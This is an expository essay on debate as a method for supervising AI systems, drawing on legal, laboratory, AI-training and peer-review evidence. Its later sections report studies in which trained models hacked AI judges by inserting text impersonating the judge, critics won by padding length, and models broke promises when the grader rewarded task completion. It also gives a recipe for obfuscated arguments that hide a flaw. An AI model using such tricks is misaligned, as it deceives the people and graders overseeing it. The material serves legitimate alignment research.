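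The best evidence that advocates' quality changes verdicts comes from murder cases in Philadelphia, which Anderson and Heaton (2012) studied in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* The city assigned one in five poor defendants to public defenders, essentially at random, and the others to private lawyers whom the court appointed, so the two groups of defendants should have been equally guilty on average. Compared with the appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the probability of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. The private lawyers had low pay and worked in relative isolation, whereas the public defenders worked in teams.

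These effects are too large for anyone to claim that the facts alone decide murder cases, but we can't infer from them which group received more accurate verdicts. The public defenders may have saved innocent people whom weaker lawyers would have failed, or won better outcomes for guilty ones.

### AI debaters who believe one side

AI debate could avoid some of this inequality. Two copies of one model have the same skill, and the experimenter can give them the same computing power. But the two sides may still be unequal if the model is better at defending the answer it would give on its own.

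In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this with four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They began with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each model every question five times, then again in different words, and counted a stable answer as a belief. They kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently and had the models debate both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

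All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. They were also more persuasive in consultancy, where they had no opponent. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another of their results makes that reading doubtful. They asked a separate model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, without saying which was which. It rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. So debaters won more often when defending their beliefs, even though those arguments were rated lower. A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with them. The judge chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. Models that learn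 from similar text may well share moral views, in which case the judge would already believe the debater's side.

An advantage for the answers debaters believe helps the judge only if those beliefs are true. Suppose that the side the debaters believe wins 70% of the time. If their beliefs are right on 90% of questions, the judge will be right on 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). That is well below the 90% that the judge would get by hearing what the debaters believe, which is what debate is supposed to elicit. If their beliefs are right on only 40% of a set of hard questions, the judge will be right on 46%. Two copies of one model have the same misconceptions, so the copy that has to defend the truth may do it badly.

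Carro and colleagues described to each model a judge who disagreed with it, then asked which side it wanted to argue. The models chose to argue against their own beliefs far more often than when they knew nothing about the judge. This is a small version of Frankel's complaint, because a debater trying to persuade chooses what the judge wants to hear. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect on accuracy.

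### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The most serious objection to AI debate concerns obfuscated arguments, and it came from people who were trying to make debate work. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They fixed several problems. To stop debaters from evading questions, for example, they made each debater state definite claims, and the debate then moved to one disputed claim at a time. But no rule change could stop dishonest debaters from building long arguments that both sides knew contained a mistake neither could locate.

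The simplest example uses a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number is not prime, but there is no publicly known way to find its factors efficiently on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into two halves and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which one he would have to know roughly where the smaller factor is. If he guesses, Alice divides that half in two, and he has to guess again. To find the factor this way, he would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row.

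This game looks just like the dispute over the number of primes below 16, which Bob won because he could count the primes in each half himself.

Barnes and Christiano don't think that the factoring trick would fool a careful judge. Bob could explain that factors are hard to find, so his failure to point to one means little. But they also give a general recipe that works for any false claim *F*:

1. Pick a related statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, as far as either debater can tell.
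2. Claim that *A* is true, and that *A* implies *F*.
3. Defend each of these claims in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time.

Exactly one of the two claims in step 2 is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false, because *A* does not imply *F* when *F* is false. The opponent knows that one of the claims is false but has only a 50% chance of picking it. Each repetition doubles the number of claims and still leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and any one of them is 99.9% likely to be true.

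The judge then sees a long argument in which nearly every step would pass inspection. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. To tell the flawed argument from the sound one, the judge would have to check most of the steps, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

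Honest arguments in the physics debates were often long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano mapped two of them and had about 30 claims in each before they were halfway through. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know physics.

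Experts often know things in ways that don't match any argument a layperson could follow, so they may not be able to find where an argument goes wrong. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may see at once that an answer is wrong and still have no idea which of 50 elementary steps contains the error.

It is less certain how common such arguments are. Barnes and Christiano built them for every physics question they were studying, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters had easier tactics, such as being vague. They concluded that judges can trust a long argument only if it is still short enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Doubly-efficient debate takes the first option by having a debater write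 out all the working.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take the second option. They no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is, and Alice has to show that he is wrong:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that it is correct.
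2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks her answer into subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that subclaim.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

Alice starts with a small reward, which is larger if Bob thinks her answer is probable. After that, she wins points from Bob when she correctly predicts the direction of his errors and loses points when she gets it wrong. In the last round, the person's judgement shows whether Bob was wrong. In earlier rounds, Bob counts as wrong if his probabilities for the subclaims don't fit the one he gave before.

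Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims that must all be true for the answer to be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob rates the answer at 0% and each subclaim at 90%, which is consistent because he expects exactly one to be false. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the judge finds it true and she gains 0.1 points. Otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She could gain if she knew which subclaims were true, but if Bob had similar ability, he would know too and would have given better probabilities.

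Brown-Cohen and colleagues use code review as a practical example. A reviewer may be unable to find the bug in a large change to a program, but can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the programmer cannot supply convincing tests, the reviewer doesn't need to find the bug to conclude that the change is unlikely to work.

Bob can also use this method to reject good arguments. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same probabilities as before. He has rejected a correct answer, and he is off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. With 100 subclaims, he would need to be off by only one point on each. Alice would then gain very little by showing that he was wrong.

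The protocol therefore works only for arguments that small errors cannot overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. For ten subclaims that must all be true, *ρ* is 10. Suppose instead that Alice claims most studies support a drug, and 60 out of 90 actually do. Fifteen of the 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so Bob would have to give each one a 25% chance of being wrong. This makes *ρ* equal to 4 for any number of studies in the same proportion. Rewards also grow by a factor of *ρ* in each round, so an honest Alice gains more when she finally exposes Bob's error than she lost in earlier rounds.

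If Alice can find a stable argument and knows whether each subclaim is true, she can win against any dishonest estimator. For any dishonest strategy that Alice might use, some estimator can keep her average reward low with only moderately more computing power than she has, even if her argument is unstable. Alice therefore cannot profit from obfuscation, but the protocol may reject true answers that both debaters know. This could happen with a long mathematical proof, since one wrong step ruins it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical claims as proofs that a computer can check, and use the protocol for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

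Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell an honest but fragile argument from a dishonest one. Prover-estimator debate does not solve that problem, because it rejects both. It also does not help when Alice knows something that she cannot break down into subclaims she can answer.

The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure in their proof needs to know the right answers, so nobody could run it to build one. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The bound would be impractically large for the 90 studies unless Alice grouped them into a few subclaims. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because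 of a mistake in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either pick a subclaim for further debate or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Suppose Alice says two-thirds of the papers on a topic support her, when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must then fail to support her, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of exposing her by picking one of them at random. If she says 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single error could reverse the result, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

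If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, a full check would cover 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one in a single debate, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose a lie. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. But Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask people for judgements and assumes nothing about how those judgements are related, so such protocols will remain unable to handle fragile arguments, whatever their rules.

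In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether AI systems can learn to play these games. They tried to train a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, using small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and with the smallest model, its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability of about 50%.

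Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and how models learn. Their experiment cannot distinguish that explanation from a simpler one, that the models were too weak to break down an argument. They also kept the debates short and did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was built to solve, so their result is weak evidence of how well far stronger models would handle that problem.

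## The view that the prospect of a reply keeps speakers truthful

A program chair of NAACL 2013, a computational linguistics conference, called its rebuttal phase "useless, except insofar as it can be cathartic to authors". *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) quotes this remark among many complaints that reviewers seldom change their scores.

Most of the benefit of a reply may come before it is given, while the speaker is deciding what to claim. A reviewer who knows that the authors will answer may check a doubtful objection before making it, and a witness who expects questions may decide not to make something up. Supporters and critics of having advocates argue opposite sides mostly overlook this effect. They argue about what happens once a judge has heard a false claim, which assumes that a reply can help only by changing the verdict.

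### When lying stops paying

A small model shows when this could happen. Suppose that a false statement earns the speaker *G* if it survives and costs *L* if a reply exposes it, and that the chance of exposure is *d*. Telling the truth earns nothing and costs nothing. Lying then pays on average only if

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*

If a speaker would lose as much from being exposed as they would gain from a successful lie, lying stops being worthwhile once *d*, the chance of exposure, passes one half. If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of exposure is enough. If exposure brings no loss, even a 99% chance of it won't deter anyone.

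In a hypothetical case, 100 speakers would each profit from a false statement, *G* equals *L*, and the judge believes every statement until a reply exposes it.

| Chance of exposure | False statements | Verdicts that replies correct | False statements that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replies correct no verdicts in the top row, because they are useless, or in the bottom row, because they have stopped speakers from lying. Between these extremes, better replies correct more verdicts, until they are good enough to deter lying and the number suddenly falls to zero. With real speakers the fall would be gradual, because some have more to gain from lying than others. Someone who sees that replies change few verdicts therefore can't tell whether the replies are ineffective or are deterring lies.

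Testing whether the prospect of a reply keeps speakers truthful requires comparing speakers who expect a reply with speakers who don't. Conference records are poorly suited to this because conferences without a rebuttal phase also have different reviewers and papers.

The model uses one number for the chance of exposure, although that chance varies from claim to claim. A speaker who fears a reply can become honest or switch to falsehoods that are harder to refute, such as vague claims or the obfuscated arguments that defeated Barnes and Christiano's honest debaters. The prospect of a reply should therefore deter simple lies more than elaborate ones.

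### Experts who gain from misleading the jury

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, measured truthfulness directly in a laboratory, using questions with known answers. They gave 324 students mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, with two possible answers and 60 seconds for each. Students won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a question blank.

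Before each question, the experimenters picked two students at random to be experts and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then reported an answer to the other students, who acted as jurors. One expert won 50 cents for every juror who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every juror who answered wrongly. The other expert's payoffs were the reverse. The jurors knew that one expert wanted to help them and the other wanted to mislead them, but not which was which. The experts changed with each question, so none could build a reputation.

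In the simplest version, the experts just named an answer. Other versions added one of these rules:

- **Penalty.** An expert paid $1, $5 or $15 for a false statement.
- **Verification.** The experimenters replaced false statements with the correct answer before the jurors heard them, either always or half the time. In some versions, an expert whose false statement they caught also paid $1 or $2.
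- **Reasons.** The experts had three turns each to give reasons and respond to the other's reasons, either free or for $1 a turn. The jurors then read a transcript.

A control group answered the questions without any experts. Boudreau and McCubbins report estimated changes in probability, not raw rates. The table gives these changes in percentage points, relative to the simplest version for the experts' truthfulness and to the control group for the jurors' accuracy. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

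| Version | Expert tells the truth | Juror answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | (baseline) | +14* |
| $1 penalty | +41 | +51 |
| $5 penalty | +45 | +50 |
| $15 penalty | +44 | +56 |
| Verification half the time | +5* | +23 |
| Verification half the time, $1 if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Verification always | +22* | +54 |
| Verification always, $1 if caught | +46 | +58 |
| Free reasons | −11* | +44 |
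| Reasons at $1 a turn | −5* | +43 |

The results for verification fit the model well. When the experimenters checked half the statements but didn't fine experts for lying, an expert who lied lost nothing when caught and could still profit the rest of the time, and truthfulness barely changed. A fine of just $1 made experts much more truthful.

The model doesn't explain why such a small penalty worked. A lie that moved two jurors from the right answer to the wrong one earned the misleading expert $2, so it was profitable even if the $1 penalty was certain. Perhaps the experts expected to fool almost nobody, or perhaps the penalty reminded them that lying was wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

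In the version most like a debate, the experts exchanged reasons, and the one who wanted to mislead the jurors lied every time, despite knowing that the other could reply. These jurors still did much better than those who heard only answers, so the reasons helped them to decide whom to believe. This is good evidence that opposed advocates inform a judge, but it also counts against the view that the prospect of a reply is enough to keep speakers truthful.

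The payoffs explain why, since the misleading expert could win only if jurors chose the wrong answer. Telling the truth would have left the expert no better off than being caught lying. The same is true of an AI debater that has to defend a wrong answer, and of a lawyer whose client is in the wrong. But a speaker who can choose which answer to defend can win by telling the truth.

### Jurors who cannot tell which expert is lying

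When the experts only named answers, jurors did well if both named the same one. They seem to have assumed that two experts with opposite interests would agree only on the truth. That assumption was nearly always correct, since both experts lied about the same question only twice. Hearing two true statements raised a juror's chance of a right answer by 37 percentage points. But if the experts disagreed, jurors had to work out for themselves who was lying.

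Spotting the lie is harder for jurors who are weak at mathematics. In Boudreau and McCubbins's *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), jurors with SAT mathematics scores above the median earned an estimated 19 cents per question when the experts only named answers, compared with 7 cents for jurors below it. The gap was no smaller than in the control group, where the figures were 16 and 9 cents. Jurors who needed the experts' help had no way to choose between them, because they could not get close enough to solving the problem themselves to spot the lie.

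Penalties removed the gap between sophisticated jurors and the others by making both experts trustworthy. With a $15 penalty, sophisticated jurors earned 36 cents and the others 35. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that reasons closed the gap too, but the evidence for this is weaker. When reasons cost $1 a turn, sophisticated jurors earned 35 cents and the others 24. That 11-cent difference is not statistically significant, but it is almost as large as the 12-cent gap in the simplest version of the experiment.

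Reasons also did little for jurors on hard questions, meaning those that fewer than half of the control group answered correctly:

| | Earnings per easy question | Earnings per hard question |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Answers only | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Free reasons | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| $1 penalty | 44 cents | 36 cents |

On hard questions, jurors who read the experts' reasons earned no more than jurors who heard only their answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect the reasons were too difficult to follow, or that the experts resorted to accusing each other of lying. Penalties did help on these questions, because jurors could rely on a truthful expert without understanding the mathematics.

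This makes deterrence attractive for supervising AI systems, where the hard questions matter most. But Boudreau and McCubbins could fine every liar because they had an answer key. A supervisor without an answer key has to rely on the opponent's reply to expose a lie, and on a judge who can understand that reply.

### How verdicts shape later answers

Training reinforces whatever earns a high reward, so an AI model that starts with no tendency to avoid refutable claims can acquire one over thousands of debates, without having to foresee a reply.

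The rewards also change if the model chooses its own answer, as in proposer-critic debate. Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 if the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. With a critic present, the judge rejects false answers with probability *d* and true answers with probability *f*. The average reward is then 1 − *f* for a true answer and 1 − *d* for a false one, so training favours true answers whenever *d* is greater than *f*, and *d* no longer has to exceed one half.

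A judge can therefore be wrong very often and still push a model in the right direction. If the judge rejects 90% of false answers and 60% of true ones, most verdicts on true answers are wrong, but the model is still rewarded four times as often for a true answer as for a false one. The danger is that *d* and *f* become equal, which happens if the model learns to get false answers past the judge as easily as true ones, or if the critic learns to persuade the judge to reject everything. Either can happen during training, because the debaters keep changing and the judge usually doesn't.

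Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025) considered what debate training would have to achieve in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate and continues to train it while it works. Their argument depends on four claims:

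1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while it works.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The first claim holds only if the model tries enough possible answers during training, because training cannot reinforce an honest answer that the model never produces. The second claim applies the deterrence argument to training, and the mathematical results on debate are attempts to establish when it holds. None of the four claims requires replies to change many verdicts. The most direct test is to measure whether debate training makes the model's first answer, given before any critic replies, more accurate.

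### First attempts to train debaters

Early training experiments measured the judge's accuracy rather than the speakers' truthfulness. A 2023 attempt at Anthropic found no significant improvement. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to find one, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a model to win debates against copies of itself about short stories that the judge could not read. Judges answered more accurately when they heard the trained debaters. Training consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent brought no such improvement.

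The difference between debaters and consultants suggests that the opponent mattered and training to win needn't favour empty persuasion. But the experimenters assigned each debater a wrong answer half the time, and a debater defending a wrong answer can't win by being honest, like the misleading expert in the mathematics experiment. Arnesen and colleagues therefore showed that training can make debates more informative, but didn't test whether it makes a model choose true answers.

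Wells and colleagues (2026) trained one side to propose its own solutions to competition mathematics problems and the other to criticise them, with a weaker model as judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, as Carro and colleagues note in their survey of debate training. Accuracy can improve even when the judge is misled, as long as true answers still earn more reward than false ones. Someone who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have underestimated the effect of the training.

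It is hard to generalise from this experiment because the model could already solve most of the problems before training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that this is why Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Some of the improvement may have come from learning to work within that limit.

### What happens to answers without a critic

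*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, describes a larger experiment on harder problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes to earn reward for bad answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that AI judges were easily exploited during training even on school mathematics, and that the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions.

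The DeepMind team trained a version of the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. One model learned to play two roles:

1. As Alice, it wrote a solution.
2. As Bob, it read the solution and criticised it, within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.
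3. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct.
4. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder.

For comparison, the team trained Alice without Bob, and also trained her with an answer key in place of the judge. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
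| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The gap was small, so this amounts to only about two percentage points.

More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer when she had a critic. Without one, it fell after the peak while her reward kept rising. A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, where nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked.

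When Alice trained with only the judge, she learned to insert comments in her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob, the critic. She did this in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob was present, Alice did not develop these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. This is close to what the deterrence view predicts, because tricks that worked on an unassisted judge failed when Bob was present, so training did not reinforce them.

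The team also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She obeyed at first, sometimes revealing the instruction by mistake, but with further training she ignored it, and her peak accuracy was about the same as without it. This shows that rewards can override an instruction to mislead. It is weaker evidence about the effect of critics, because the same thing happened without Bob. An instruction in a prompt is also not a good substitute for a tendency to deceive that a model has acquired in training.

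### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob found ways to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his criticisms grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. As a result, true and false solutions fared almost equally badly. The team thinks debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Word limits worked here, but they can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

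Telling Bob to be honest did not help. Under one set of instructions, he was to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting her answer. In some of his criticisms he identified steps that Alice had skipped. In others he quibbled over ambiguous wording, which seldom won a majority of the votes.

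In a separate test, the team rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. He made slow progress, although he learned to classify solutions well when the team rewarded him for that alone. His difficulty was convincing the judge, which may have been too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its assessment. The chance of exposure depends on the judge as well as the critic, so a more capable critic won't necessarily reduce the expected reward for lying.

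Persuasion also seems to transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, what the model learned from an answer key carried over much less well to new problems, while what it learned about persuading the judge was less affected. This may be because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while the mathematical techniques needed vary. If so, a model that finds a trick that works on a few problems could learn to use it on all of them.

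It is unclear whether the critic has to learn along with the speaker. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less computing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution. The researchers then favoured the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest, reasoning that training would favour them too. On programming problems, stronger selection made solutions less accurate when there was no critic and more accurate when there was one. When the researchers also selected the most damaging criticisms, it made no significant difference.

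In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that did not learn brought no improvement over the judge alone. The two results may be compatible, because picking the best of 20 solutions puts less pressure on a judge than a long training run, in which a model has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia's main analysis also covered only 28 problems, too few to detect a small benefit.

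These experiments support the second claim in the safety case only for problems with definite answers. The judge could check some of the mathematics itself, and a false solution contained a mistake that Bob could point to. The DeepMind team expects persuasive falsehoods to be harder to recognise in subjective tasks, where a critic is most needed in training.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

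If debate training does produce a model whose answers are true, the model may have learned either to tell the truth or to give whatever answer the grader rewards. The two are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards the truth.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, then trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

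| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On coding tasks, where the documents concerned style, later versions also tended more than earlier ones to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers.

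The 9% figure is encouraging for the deterrence view, because a belief about what the grader rewards was enough to make the later model keep most of its promises. But the 87% figure means that this honesty disappeared when the belief changed. Højmark and colleagues did not study debate, where a critic might well make a grader harder to please with false answers. But the critic would not stop a model from learning to please the grader. Such a model could lose its reason to be honest once it answers questions without an opponent, as Irving and colleagues expected trained systems to do much of the time.

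One remedy would be to keep checking some answers without letting the model know which. The deterrence model gives a rough estimate of how many. If an opponent exposes 90% of the false answers it examines, and the gain from a lie equals the loss from exposure, the supervisor has to check at least 56% of answers (0.5 / 0.9). If the loss is nine times the gain, 11% is enough. A developer can make the loss as large as it likes, but the penalty will also apply to true answers that the judge rejects by mistake, so a model might learn to give noncommittal answers. The continued training in Buhl and colleagues' safety case could serve as this kind of check, provided the model can't tell when it is happening.

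### Replies as a matter of fairness

People may want a right to reply even if it has no effect on accuracy, because they think it is fair. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker developed this idea in *Procedural Justice* (1975), drawing on experiments with simulated disputes. *Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976) describes an experiment from the same research programme in which people assessed five ways to settle a dispute. They liked adversarial procedure best, ahead of investigation by one or two neutral investigators, inquisitorial procedure and bargaining. This was true whether the evidence favoured them, went against them or was still unknown.

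LaTour and colleagues think people want to control how they present their case but want someone else to decide it. American volunteers might also prefer adversarial procedure because they are familiar with it, although an earlier experiment in several countries found few national differences.

People can prefer a procedure without believing it is accurate. People with the evidence against them liked adversarial procedure more than people with the evidence in their favour did. They may have hoped that presenting their own case would make up for weak evidence, and critics of advocacy worry that it can.

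Scientists also want to be heard. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of authors at PLDI 2015, a conference on programming languages, in which 96% agreed that they should be able to rebut their reviews and 88% agreed strongly. Only 44% thought their reviews were constructive and professional, and only 41% thought their reviewers had enough expertise. But at a 2017 security conference without rebuttals, only about 30% of less experienced authors and 20% of experienced ones thought a rebuttal could have persuaded the reviewers to accept their paper. The surveys covered different authors, but they suggest that many people value the right to reply without expecting it to change the decision.

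## Do author rebuttals change reviewers' scores?

Most reviewers keep the score they first gave. ICLR's website overwrites old scores, so Kargaran and colleagues saved the initial scores for the 2024 and 2025 conferences and compared them with the scores after the rebuttals. In 2024, reviewers left 81% of about 27,000 scores unchanged, raised 17% and lowered 1%. In 2025, they left 75% of about 46,000 scores unchanged, raised 23% and lowered 1%.

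Some of these reviewers had no reply to consider, because authors answered only 73% of the reviews in 2025. When they did answer, about 30% of scores went up. Of the reviewers who kept their scores, 61% wrote nothing in the discussion. An unchanged score may therefore mean that the reply failed to persuade the reviewer, that the reviewer never read it, or that there was no reply.

At ICLR 2025, 51% of papers ended with a higher average score and 3% with a lower one, which gives a different impression from counting individual scores. Kargaran and colleagues also ranked the papers by average score before and after the rebuttals. Nearly 20% of the papers that started in the top 30%, roughly the share that ICLR accepts, fell out of the top 30%. More than 40% of those that started in the top 5% fell out of the top 5%.

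### How a few changes can reorder many papers

A typical ICLR paper has four reviewers. If each independently had a 23% chance of raising their score, 65% of papers would get at least one raise (1 − 0.77⁴). The share of papers whose average score rose was lower, probably because reviewers of the same paper tend to change their scores together, but it was still about twice the share of individual scores that rose.

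A paper's rank also depends on other papers' scores. Suppose two papers both have scores of 5, 6, 6 and 6, an average of 5.75. One reviewer of the first paper raises a 6 to an 8, the next step on the scale ICLR used in those years, and the paper's average rises to 6.25. The second paper may now be rejected, although none of its reviewers changed a score.

Small score changes matter because many papers' average scores are close to the cut-off. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models ICLR 2026 as a conference that accepts the papers with the highest averages. In that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their score by one step. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) examined 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and found that 30% of overall scores changed. Most of these changed by only half a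 point, but about two-thirds of the half-point changes were at boundaries where they could change the recommendation.

So most reviewers don't change their scores, but rebuttals still change the ranking of many papers. This reordering doesn't show that conferences choose better papers as a result, because changing the same number of scores at random would also reorder the papers. The ranking is also an imperfect guide to decisions, since area chairs can depart from it.

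### The record at other conferences

Organisers who counted score changes at earlier conferences mostly saw little benefit from rebuttals. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that reviewers at this large machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, changed only 1,193 of 12,154 scores. The average score moved by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. The paper concludes that the rebuttal process "may not be very useful", but adds that some reviewers may have changed their minds without bothering to change their scores.

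At CHI 2020, a conference on human-computer interaction, authors wrote about 1.8 million words in 2,275 rebuttals. According to CHI 2020's *The effect of rebuttals*, the average score of these papers rose from 2.63 to 2.79. The average didn't change for 41% of the papers, and only six gained a full point. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 43% for reviewers who updated their reviews at ICML 2020, but a reviewer can update the text without changing the score.

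*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) examined individual reviewers' scores at ACL 2018, a computational linguistics conference. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined individual scores for 3,338 papers from ICLR 2022.

| Conference | Scores compared | Changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
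| NeurIPS 2016 | 12,154 | 10% | not reported | not reported |
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| ICLR 2022 | 12,863 | 19% | 18% | 1% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 19% | 17% | 1% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 25% | 23% | 1% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3,006 | 30% | not reported | not reported |

The figures have grown, but the table is poor evidence of a trend because the conferences use different scales and rules. ACL reviewers lowered scores as often as they raised them, while at ICLR nearly every change was an increase. Huang and colleagues suspect that ICLR's reviewers feel pressure because their reviews are public. Unlike ACL 2018, ICLR also lets authors revise the paper during the discussion, so some ICLR reviewers were scoring a better version than the one they first read.

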